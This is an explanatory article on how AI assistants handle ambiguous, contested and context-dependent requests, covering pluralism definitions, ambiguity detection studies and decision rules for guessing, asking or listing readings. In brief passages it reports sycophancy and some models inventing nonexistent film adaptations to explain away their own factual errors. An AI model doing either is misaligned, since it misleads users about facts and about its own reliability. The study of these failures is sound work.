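# Steerable and context-sensitive AI outputs: how assistants can keep interpretation open to users and cultural context

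## What it means to keep interpretation open

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. It is built on a language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. People leave a lot out of their requests, so an assistant, like a human listener, has to fill the gaps. Its designers can have it do this silently, or they can let users see and change how it has interpreted their requests.

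A user might ask an assistant that can move and delete files to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses this request as an example of a misunderstood task, in which the user wants a tidy screen and the assistant deletes all the files. The request is ambiguous because it has at least two plausible interpretations that lead to different results. The user may want the loose files sorted into folders, or may want the old ones deleted.

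In a single-answer design, the assistant picks one reading of a request and returns one result without showing the alternatives. Asked to clean up a desktop, it sorts the files or deletes them, then reports that the desktop is clean. In an open-interpretation design, the assistant shows the user its reading, asks about it, or lets the user change it. It might ask, "Shall I sort the files or delete the ones you no longer need?" It might also sort the files, say that it has deleted nothing, and offer to remove the old ones. If the user only wanted instructions, it could give a multi-answer, a single response with separate steps for sorting and for deleting.

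An assistant that acts on a single interpretation does nothing wrong by sorting the files, and it saves time for a user who wanted them sorted, but it causes a problem when it deletes them.

### Three reasons why one answer may not serve

A single answer can also fall short when the question is unambiguous. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" This is a contested question, because reasonable people understand it in the same way but disagree about the answer. Other questions are clear and uncontested, but the right answer depends on the user's setting. For example, the number to call for an ambulance is 999 in London and 911 in Chicago.

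The remedy depends on what the request leaves out. In the desktop example, the assistant lacks a fact about what the user wants, so it can ask or state its assumption. In the car-free streets example, no fact about the user would settle the question, so the assistant can lay out the main positions or argue from a perspective the user names. In the ambulance example, the assistant needs a location and should then give a single number.

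Assistants work badly when their designers mix up these remedies. A list of emergency numbers for twenty countries is accurate but nearly useless to someone whose friend has collapsed. Asking what "car-free" means wastes a turn. An assistant that works out which side the user favours and argues for it unasked drifts into sycophancy, the habit of shifting answers towards what the user seems to believe or want to hear, even when that makes them less accurate or balanced.

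Real requests can combine the three. "What time is the football on tonight?" is ambiguous on its own, but a user in Leeds almost certainly means soccer and a user in Dallas probably means American football, so knowing where the user is removes most of the ambiguity.

An assistant should also leave some ambiguities unresolved. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, draw on hermeneutics, the humanities' theory of interpretation, and point out that deciding whether "light" means illumination or weight is a useful task with a definite result. But a poem loses much of its richness if someone resolves every ambiguity in it. A student who asks what a poem means usually has no single reading in mind for the assistant to discover, and wants to see the several readings the poem supports.

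### Three kinds of pluralism

Most formal work on answering in more than one way concerns contested questions. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three definitions that later researchers have largely adopted. They first distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of a significant part of the population. The set of all reasonable answers to a question $x$ is the Overton window, $W(x)$, a term they borrow from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

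Car-free streets can illustrate all three definitions. Wu and Bodhwani imagine three positions: expand the streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. In their imagined population, 50 per cent hold the first position, 30 per cent the second and 20 per cent the third.

Under Overton pluralism, a single response presents the whole range of reasonable views, regardless of how popular each one is.

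Steerable pluralism means that the model answers faithfully from a perspective it is told to take. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the model is told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, and a good response explains that priority and follows it through. A model that responds with a stereotype of disabled people fails, even though the instruction changed its answer.

Distributional pluralism concerns many samples at once. The model's answers should occur as often as they do in a stated population, which Wu and Bodhwani write as

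$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $y$ is an answer, $g$ the population, $M$ the model and $H$ the humans. Asked a hundred times, the model should favour broad expansion about fifty times, exemptions about thirty and current access about twenty.

A model can satisfy this last definition perfectly while each user sees only one answer, and one user in five sees only the case for current access. Such a model is useful to a researcher simulating a survey but of little help to a resident trying to make up her mind. The definition also depends heavily on which population is chosen. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer some option. A model that swaps the two figures matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but misrepresents both groups.

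The Overton and steerable definitions matter most to someone designing an assistant, but research has given them unequal attention. Wu and Bodhwani's survey found 29 works that tied a pluralism objective to an actual group of people. Some works had several targets, so the survey made 38 assignments, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton.

Researchers can score how well a response covers a range of views with precision and recall, two standard machine learning measures. Suppose an assistant lists four views on car-free streets, and two of them are among the three reasonable positions. Precision is the share of the listed views that are reasonable, 2/4 or 0.50. Recall is the share of the reasonable positions that the assistant listed, 2/3 or about 0.67. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives about 0.57 here and is high only when both are high. An assistant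 that lists only one reasonable position has perfect precision, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.50. The two F1 scores are close even though the responses are very different, so it helps to look at precision and recall separately.

### Why assistants settle on one answer

Much of the tendency towards a single answer comes from training. Developers first train a language model to predict text. As Sorensen and colleagues explain, this training encourages the model to reproduce different answers roughly as often as people wrote them. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on additional data, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings or preferences.

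Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the assistant that sorts the desktop and 40 prefer the one that deletes old files. Sorting has the higher average score, so training pushes the model towards sorting. The model has no incentive to delete files for the other 40, or to recognise that some people want that. Sorensen and colleagues say that such methods fit the "average" preference and treat variation between people as noise. They add that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which may work against responses that lay out several views. This may help explain why models often answer an ambiguous request without asking for clarification.

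Sorensen and colleagues also measured the effect on distributional pluralism. They gave multiple-choice survey questions to several models before and after this later training, and compared the answers with those of people in various countries, using a distance measure where 0 means identical distributions. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2. It also rose in nearly every other comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though the team urged caution because it could not confirm how the two versions were related. These models are small and old by current standards, and choosing a survey option is quite different from writing a reply. The result supports the claim that training narrows a model's answers, but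 it does not show that a model has lost the ability to describe other views when asked.

Chain-of-thought reasoning and the system prompt also affect what the user sees. In chain-of-thought reasoning, which many current models use, the model produces intermediate steps before its final answer. It may consider both sorting and deleting in those steps but return only one. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company running an assistant places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A company can use it to make the assistant ask before deleting anything, without retraining the model.

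### The case for single answers

Many questions have one right answer, and a user who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level doesn't need a range of opinions. Advocates of pluralism accept this. Sorensen and colleagues see less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective, as in a two-player game, and Kommers and colleagues grant that standard tests with one right answer work for well-defined tasks. Looking for a range of views can even do harm. If designers define the Overton window badly, the result is false balance, in which a fringe position is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that the models of 2024 struggled to do this.

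Alternatives also take time. A clarifying question adds a turn and multiple answers add reading, and every user spends that time, including those whose meaning the assistant would have guessed. The delay is worse on a smart speaker, where users can't skip down a list as readers can and have to remember the first option when they hear the third. Wu and Bodhwani also concede that reducing preferences to one can be useful when a system must choose an action. For example, an assistant that books a restaurant can describe five tables but should reserve only one.

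Keeping interpretation open can also conflict with equal treatment. Two people who ask a benefits office how long they have to appeal should get the same deadline. An answer that is the same for everyone is easier to check, and easier to challenge when it is wrong. When answers vary with the user, some of the variation may come from the assistant's guesses about who that user is, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broadly defined attributes risks stereotyping. They also consider distributional pluralism a poor fit for controlled environments such as customer support, where a company does not want its refund policy to depend on which answer the model samples.

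Better models strengthen the case for giving a single answer to an ambiguous request, but only when the user already has an intention to infer. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI says it wants its models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and to understand human intentions and values. An assistant that knows its user keeps tax records on the desktop can rule out deletion without asking. But the person who asks about car-free streets may not have made up her mind, in which case even a very capable model has no view to infer.

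### "Doing AI Differently" and the case against

The broadest objection to the single answer comes from the humanities. *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper with more than fifty authors, led from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Edinburgh. Earlier AI systems mostly produced numbers, while current ones produce texts and images, which have more in common with the documents humanists study than with equations. The meaning of such material depends on its context, and the paper argues that no viewpoint exists outside all contexts. Yet people often perceive AI systems as speaking from such an "objective" viewpoint. Because many applications now rely on a few similar models, the same blind spots recur across them.

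The paper therefore calls for "interpretive depth", meaning that systems should handle context, ambiguity and several valid perspectives as core capabilities. One of its examples is software that transcribes medical consultations, which can lose the sensory and emotional detail in a patient's account. The paper proposes letting patients review and annotate the transcript. This is effectively an open-interpretation design, because patients can see how the system has read their words and correct it.

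The argument is persuasive for a patient's story and much less so for an appeal deadline. Even if every answer comes from some viewpoint, it does not follow that users benefit when an assistant shows them others. Doing so might slow users down, confuse them or leave them no better informed, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

Hemment and colleagues propose three lines of research. "Interpretive technologies" would represent multiple perspectives through new training strategies, new ways of testing, and interfaces that can express ambiguity. "Alternative architectures" would widen the range of designs beyond today's dominant ones. "Human-AI ensembles" would have people and AI systems work together in ways that preserve human agency. They estimate this would cost £10 million to £20 million over five years.

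All this is a research agenda with no tested system behind it. The paper calls it a "high-risk research direction" because much of interpretation is hard to formalise, and it lists prototypes that beat conventional models on interpretive tasks as a future measure of success. It offers the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that the approach works, saying that DeepSeek reached competitive performance by bringing humanities scholars into its technical teams, but a model's overall performance cannot show what those scholars contributed. The paper's remark that reliance on similar designs had gone along with stagnating performance has held up poorly, given how fast models improved in the following year. It is more careful about dangers, warning that a system good at reading cultural context could also manipulate people more effectively, and might reinforce dominant interpretations while sidelining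 dissent.

The follow-up work is at an early stage too. After the white paper appeared, UKRI, the UK's national research funder, invited researchers to express interest in new projects through a funding call titled *Shaping AI design through the humanities*. Kommers and colleagues, several of whom worked on the white paper, have since proposed that tests of AI systems be repeated over time, involve people, and measure cultural context as well as the model's output. They describe this as an emerging framework, and they have not yet shown that an assistant with more interpretive depth serves its users better than one that gives a single good answer.

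## Recognising that a request has more than one reading

An assistant can delete files that its user wanted sorted without noticing that the request could mean either. It has to detect a second reading before it can ask the user about it or show it. Researchers treat this detection as a separate task and mostly study it on short factual questions, where they can look up an answer for each reading.

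Studies of ambiguous questions usually use AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions from an existing benchmark, looked for every plausible answer to each, and rewrote the question to fit each answer. They found that more than half of the benchmark's questions were ambiguous. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, give the example "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" Merry Clayton sang on the recording, but Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour, so someone who knows only the recording would not notice the ambiguity.

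### Six types of ambiguity

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, define six types of ambiguity for questions like these, plus a category for leftovers.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The date or period | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?" (several unrelated characters) |
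| Version | Which form of one work or product | "Who played Annie?" (films of 1982, 1999 and 2014) |
| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (a continent, a front or a battle) |
| Meaning | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (different dates in the US and UK) |

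The type of ambiguity often determines what an assistant should ask, such as which year the user means if the time is missing, or which country if the place is missing. When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited identity more often than people did, version also more often but by a smaller margin, and scope much less often. A detector built on such a model may therefore do poorly on questions like the one about the First World War.

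Requests that depend on the user's location are a borderline case of ambiguity. A viewer in Manchester who asks about MasterChef Junior doesn't think her question is unclear, and the assistant lacks only her location, as in the ambulance example. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but omit information needed to solve it. According to the paper, underspecification is harder to detect because nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing, whereas the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings. The Gimme Shelter question makes this distinction seem less sharp, because nothing in its wording hints at a tour and only someone who knows the band's history would see the second reading.

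### What models notice and what they do

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. They gave these questions to ten models, six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The paper lists the Claude models as version 3.5 in the main text and 4.5 in an appendix, but either way all ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

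Su and Cardie ran three tests. In the first, the models simply answered the questions. In the second, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous and gave a short explanation. In the third, another model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each response from the first test as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question, or a mixture of these. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without retrieved documents, which were Wikipedia passages given to the model along with the question.

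Accuracy without documents averaged 54 per cent on clear questions and 46 per cent on ambiguous ones. The results of the other two tests, again without documents, look like this for six of the models:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked | Clear questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
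| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models, all except GPT-4, recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones. Yet GPT-4.1, which recognised three quarters of them, asked for clarification on only about two of the 575. Claude Haiku asked most often, roughly 5 per cent of the time, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

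The set-up explains some of this, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer, and a model that follows that instruction will rarely ask for clarification. But when Baan and colleagues gave six other models only the question, the models still asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3 per cent of AmbigQA questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* that models from 2026 still tend to answer first in conversation. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever people rate as helpful, though they did not test this by training a model differently.

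With retrieved documents, models answered more accurately and asked fewer clarifying questions. Average accuracy rose to 67 per cent on clear questions and 55 per cent on ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3 to 0.3. Six models recognised fewer ambiguous questions when given the passages, and four recognised more. GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 80 to 62 per cent, while its accuracy on clear questions rose from 38 to 64. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't search them for a second reading. If so, an assistant with a search tool is especially likely to miss an ambiguity, because it can nearly always find a relevant page.

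### False alarms

The first column of that table is encouraging, but the second shows that many of the models also judged clear questions ambiguous. Developers therefore have to do more than make models ask for clarification when they recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o judged 62 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous, and six of the ten models misjudged more than half of them. A program that called every question ambiguous would have been right on 575 of the 1,000. GPT-4.1, the best of the ten, was right on about 639, and six of the models did worse than the program.

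A detector's false alarms do more harm when most requests are clear. Suppose that one request in ten is ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, a detector with GPT-4o's error rates would catch 80 of the 100 ambiguous ones but also flag about 557 of the 900 clear ones. About seven out of eight flags would be false, so an assistant that acted on them would mostly question users who had been clear.

The dataset may explain some of the errors. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, checked AmbigQA by hand and found clear questions labelled as ambiguous. "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" has one answer, but AmbigQA counts it as ambiguous because one of the rewrites asks about the first woman, so a model loses a mark for correctly calling the question clear. Tang and colleagues also found that annotators had overlooked valid readings of ambiguous questions.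 If they also overlooked some in the questions marked clear, a few of the false alarms were correct. Baan and colleagues suspect that people, too, would struggle to pick out the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA.

Newer models seem to raise far fewer false alarms when they have to list the competing answers. Tang and colleagues gave 100 clear questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and told it to list every answer that could be correct under any reasonable reading. Its list matched the reference exactly on 84 of them, so it gave a spurious second answer on at most 16. Listing answers is a different task from judging whether a question is ambiguous, and the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that must give a different answer for each reading has less room to call a question unclear without showing how.

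### Detecting ambiguity by sampling

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) presents Intent-Sim, a method in which the model plays the user several times and a program measures how much these simulated users disagree. The model is not asked to judge whether the request is ambiguous.

One of their examples is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model first writes a single clarifying question, which here is whether the user means awards won or nominations. It then replies to that question as the user might, ten times in their experiments, with some randomness in each reply. A smaller language model compares the replies and groups those that mean the same thing. In this case 80 per cent meant awards won and 20 per cent meant nominations. The method treats these shares as probabilities and computes their entropy, a standard measure of spread:

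$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of replies in group $i$. Entropy is zero when all the replies agree, and it rises as they divide more evenly or into more groups.

Zhang and Choi sample the user's replies rather than the final answers, because answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the user. A model that hasn't learned how many awards Houston won will give a different number each time even when the question is clear, and asking the user what she meant would not help.

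The original method ranks a batch of requests by entropy and selects the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent for clarification. A working assistant receives requests one at a time, so it needs a fixed threshold instead. Dutta and colleagues therefore adapted the method to draw eight samples and ask the user for clarification when the entropy exceeds 0.5.

Suppose the request is "clean up my desktop", and six of the eight imagined users want the files sorted while two want old ones deleted. With natural logarithms,

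$$H = -(0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) \approx 0.56,$$

which is above 0.5, so the assistant asks. If the samples split seven to one,

$$H = -(0.875 \ln 0.875 + 0.125 \ln 0.125) \approx 0.38,$$

and the assistant sorts the files without asking.

The result depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2 the same splits give 0.81 and 0.54, so the assistant asks both times. Zhang and Choi don't specify a base and don't need to, because changing it doesn't affect a ranking. With a fixed threshold, however, the base affects when the assistant asks. For eight samples, a threshold of 0.5 in natural logarithms means asking when at least two guesses differ from the majority, while in base 2 it means asking when even one does. Anyone who reuses the threshold needs to check the base in the code. Entropy also ignores how harmful a mistake would be, so six guesses for deleting and two for sorting also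 score 0.56 in natural logarithms.

Intent-Sim's measured advantage was small. Zhang and Choi tested it with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models on three tasks: answering AmbigQA questions, translating English sentences that have two possible French translations, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored each method by how often it ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that would not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across the six combinations of model and task they report, and came first in four. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, clarifying the 10 per cent of questions it ranked highest captured 17 per cent of the improvement available from clarifying all of them, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. Measuring the entropy of the answers, without simulating the user, did equally well there. These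 are old models, but Dutta and colleagues found that the method also made little difference in conversations with GPT-5.4.

### What sampling misses

Low entropy is often a good reason not to ask for clarification. Zhang and Choi point out that "She's from Boston" hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. But the method measures how much the model's own guesses vary, and real users may vary more. Low entropy therefore can't show whether a confident model is right about what the user wants. If all eight imagined users want old files deleted, the entropy is zero and the assistant deletes them, even if many real users wanted them sorted.

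In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) show that models often answer ambiguous questions confidently. They wrote 539 sets of matched questions, in which one version has a single answer and another lacks a necessary detail. For instance, one question asks which football club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming them. Five models, including GPT-4.1, asked for the missing detail at most 3.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise they picked an interpretation, and they tended to pick the same one each time they were sampled. As a result, standard uncertainty measures were lower on these unanswerable questions than on clear questions that the models got wrong.

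The team then scored how well each measure identified the responses a system should withhold, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When the unanswerable questions were added to the clear ones, the average score for semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, fell from 0.59 to 0.44. Newer models did not fix this. On GPT-5.6, the score for one measure of agreement between samples fell from 0.62 to 0.20. The instructions probably worsened the results because they required a one-sentence answer and nothing else. The 16 methods tested did not include Intent-Sim, which asks a clarifying question that could at least reveal the alternative readings. Intent-Sim still fails if every imagined user gives the same reply.

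A model may also be unable to sample a reading because it lacks the knowledge behind it. Tang and colleagues use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that knows only the later film will say Johansson every time. They therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number a given model can supply. They tested detectors, including Intent-Sim, on model ambiguity, and most of the earlier methods scored close to chance, even though such methods do well against ordinary labels. The distinction is useful for deciding what a model can do next, but it offers little to a user who meant the 1967 film, because the approach recommends that a model that knows only the 2016 film give its answer, which is wrong for her.

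Models can also produce readings, when asked, that rarely appear in repeated samples. On 100 AmbigQA questions that Tang and colleagues had corrected by hand, sampling fifty answers from GPT-5.5 recovered 58 per cent of the answers the model could supply, while a single instruction to list all plausible answers recovered 69 per cent. Repeated sampling mostly returns the same reading, so with a strong model, asking directly for the alternatives takes fewer requests and finds more of them.

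The opposite failure occurs when a request is clear but the model's sampled answers differ. Baan and colleagues showed each model ten of its own answers and let it decide whether to reply, ask for clarification or decline. Some models explained their factual errors by inventing ambiguities, such as nonexistent film adaptations to account for the different actors they had named. Seeing the samples could also make requests for clarification less well targeted. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the question, 77 per cent of the questions on which it asked for clarification were ambiguous. That share fell to 64 per cent when it could also see its ten answers.

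AmbigQA is poorly suited to showing whether a model's most frequent reading is what the user meant, because its annotators worked out the possible intentions afterwards, without access to the people who had typed the questions. Baan and colleagues also describe the dataset as very US-centred. If asked the earlier question about what time the football is on, a model could guess American football eight times out of eight, with an entropy of zero, and be right for nearly everyone in Dallas but wrong for nearly everyone in Leeds. Baan and colleagues call for new datasets that record what people from different cultural backgrounds actually meant.

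## Choosing whether to guess, ask or list several readings

When an assistant finds two readings of a request, it can guess by answering the likelier one without mentioning the other, ask the user a clarifying question, or list answers to both. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a scoring problem. A designer sets penalties for questions and long answers, and the model tries to choose the option with the best score.

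### A price for questions and words

The rule gives each conversation a score, called the reward:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha n - \beta w$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and applies to the answer the user ends up with. The assistant asks $n$ clarifying questions and uses $w$ words in its final answer. The designer sets a penalty for each question, $\alpha$, and for each word, $\beta$, both in points of accuracy. Asking a question is therefore worthwhile when it raises expected accuracy by more than $\alpha$, and listing several readings is worthwhile when the gain exceeds $\beta$ times the number of words added.

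One of the paper's ambiguous questions is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's team or the women's. Suppose 70 per cent of people who ask this mean the men's team and 30 per cent the women's. Suppose also that the assistant always answers correctly once it has the right reading, and that a list takes 30 more words than a single answer. Guessing then scores 70, asking scores $100 - \alpha$ and listing scores $100 - 30\beta$.

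| Price of a question (α) | Price of a word (β) | Guess | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 | 70 | **80** | 79 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 70 | 65 | **79** |
| 35 | 5 | **70** | 65 | −50 |

With the first pair of penalties, asking scores one point higher than listing. When the penalty for questions rises, listing scores highest. When the penalty for words rises too, guessing scores highest, because a question would deduct 35 points to gain 30 and a list would deduct 150. The example counts only the extra words because all three options include an answer of at least a few words, and penalizing those would lower the three scores equally.

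The 70–30 split affects only the score for guessing. The choice between asking and listing depends on whether $\alpha$ is larger than $30\beta$, so the length of the list can decide it. With the first pair of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a list with 28 extra words would have scored better than the question. With those values, guessing beats both when the likelier reading has a probability above 80 per cent. A single-answer design is therefore the right choice for any request whose meaning the assistant can guess that reliably.

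Lists also get longer as the number of readings grows. With five readings and 30 words for each extra reading, the penalty for a list is 84 points at $\beta = 0.7$, while the penalty for a question is still 20. The rule slightly favors questions here because it penalizes words in the final answer but not in the question, which is also long if it names five options.

### Training a model to follow the prices

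Berant and colleagues wanted one model that would change its behaviour whenever the prices changed. They trained it by self-play, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Both started as Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. The training went as follows:

1. A program takes a question from a dataset that gives its possible readings and the correct answer to each. It picks one reading at random and shows it to the simulated user.
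2. The simulated user passes on only the original question. The assistant receives it together with the two prices, which the program draws at random: 0, 2 or 20 for a question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 for a word.
3. The assistant guesses, asks or lists. It can ask only once, and after the reply it can give either a single answer or a list. The simulated user has to reply without simply repeating the intended reading.
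4. The simulated user takes a final answer from what the assistant wrote, and the program scores it with the formula.
5. After 192 such conversations, the program discards those with very inaccurate answers and those in which the simulated user ignored the assistant. For each question and pair of prices, it then finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the readings.
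6. The team fine-tunes the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, one for each reading, and repeats the whole process with the updated assistant. They did three rounds.

The averaging in the fifth step stops the assistant from learning from lucky guesses. If the simulated user means the men's team, an assistant that guesses the men's team gets full accuracy without the penalty for asking a question. Training on the highest-scoring conversation alone would reward that guess, even though it fails whenever the user means the women's team. When the researchers dropped this step and trained for one round, the reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was −11.5 instead of 2.0. On their second dataset, the step made a difference of only about one point.

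That second dataset, PACIFIC, consists of questions about companies' financial documents, which only the assistant can see. "What was the net carrying amount of long-term debt?" is ambiguous if the table gives figures for two years. The team also filtered AmbigQA, keeping only questions on which a Gemini model agreed with the human labels. This table shows the average rewards:

| Strategy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
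|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Always list | −46.5 | −25.4 | −21.4 | −4.0 |
| Untrained, with the rule in its prompt | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Trained by self-play | **6.6** | **31.4** | **54.3** | **65.7** |

The trained model did best in every column. Always guessing beat always asking everywhere except on PACIFIC's ambiguous questions. Some of the trained model's lead over always guessing came from learning to phrase answers well. As a check, the team fine-tuned a model only on good direct answers, and on AmbigQA it scored 3.6 on ambiguous questions and 31.0 on clear ones. Learning when to ask or list therefore added about three points on the ambiguous questions and almost nothing on the clear ones. The model fine-tuned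 on direct answers did badly on PACIFIC, where it started giving lists.

Listing scores very low largely because of the penalties for length. The scores are averages over all nine pairs, in which the penalty averages 1.9 points per word, so 30 extra words lose 58 points. A designer whose users can skim a page would set a much lower penalty and could reach the opposite conclusion.

Asking also helped much less on AmbigQA than the Louisville example suggests. It raised the untrained model's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 14.3 to 16.3 there, but from 52.3 to 62.7 on PACIFIC. Asking is only worthwhile if the assistant can use the reply. A model as small as Gemma 2 9B can't answer most AmbigQA questions even with the right reading, whereas the answers to PACIFIC questions are in the document. By the rule, the two-point gain on AmbigQA doesn't justify asking at a penalty of 2 per question,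 let alone 20.

### Do stronger models follow the prices without training?

Berant and colleagues also gave the rule to two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, without training them. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, both were more accurate than the trained Gemma model (24.0 and 30.6, compared with 19.9), but they used questions and lists so wastefully that their rewards were much lower (−15.4 and −19.9, compared with 6.6). On clear questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's greater knowledge more than made up for this, and it scored 51.8, compared with 31.4 for the trained model and 28.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

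Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly asked more questions when they were penalised, going from 24 per cent of conversations with no penalty to 50 per cent with a 20-point penalty. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked fewer, dropping from 34 to 22 per cent, but still gave lists 58 per cent of the time when the penalty on words was highest. As penalties rose, the trained model cut its questions from 55 to 18 per cent and its lists from 29 to 9 per cent. At penalties it had not met in training, its rates fell between those for the neighbouring penalties. Google has since released stronger models, which may adjust to the penalties better.

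These are rates over many conversations, and the trained model was less dependable on individual questions. Among questions where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether the model should ask, it made the right change on 45 per cent in AmbigQA and 62 per cent in PACIFIC. When the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5, it correctly added or dropped a list only 9 and 14 per cent of the time. Steerability means that a setting reliably changes the output in the way requested. By that standard, the control over questions works about half the time and the control over lists rarely works, so a user who asked for shorter answers would often see no difference.

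### When some mistakes are worse than others

The reward treats every wrong answer alike. That suits trivia but not the desktop request, where wrongly deleting files is much worse than wrongly sorting them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use an older idea from decision theory that allows for this. The value of information is the amount by which an answer to a question is expected to improve the decision that follows:

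$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's current probabilistic belief about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action given that belief. Each possible reply $y$ to question $q$ has probability $p(y)$ and would change the belief to $b_y$. The assistant asks when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking. In the Louisville example, the best guess is worth 70 and a reply would raise that to 100, so the question is worth 30, the same as under the earlier rule.

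The two rules lead to different choices for the request "clean up my desktop". Suppose doing what the user wanted is worth 100. Sorting the files when the user wanted old ones deleted is worth 40, because the user can still delete them, and deleting files the user wanted to keep is worth −500. Asking a question first subtracts 20.

If the assistant thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the user wants sorting, then sorting is worth $0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 40 = 85$. A question could add only 15, so the assistant should sort the files without asking. If it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the user wants deletion, then deleting is worth $0.75 \times 100 - 0.25 \times 500 = -50$ and sorting is worth $0.25 \times 100 + 0.75 \times 40 = 55$. A question could now add 45, so the assistant should ask. If it can't ask, it should sort, even though deletion is the more likely reading.

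To estimate these quantities, Dong and colleagues have the language model assign a probability to each thing the user might want. For a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, the model predicts how the user would reply and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined reply. A program then does the calculation and selects the best question, or stops if none is useful enough to outweigh the penalty for asking it. The method needs no training, but the designer has to supply the values and the penalty.

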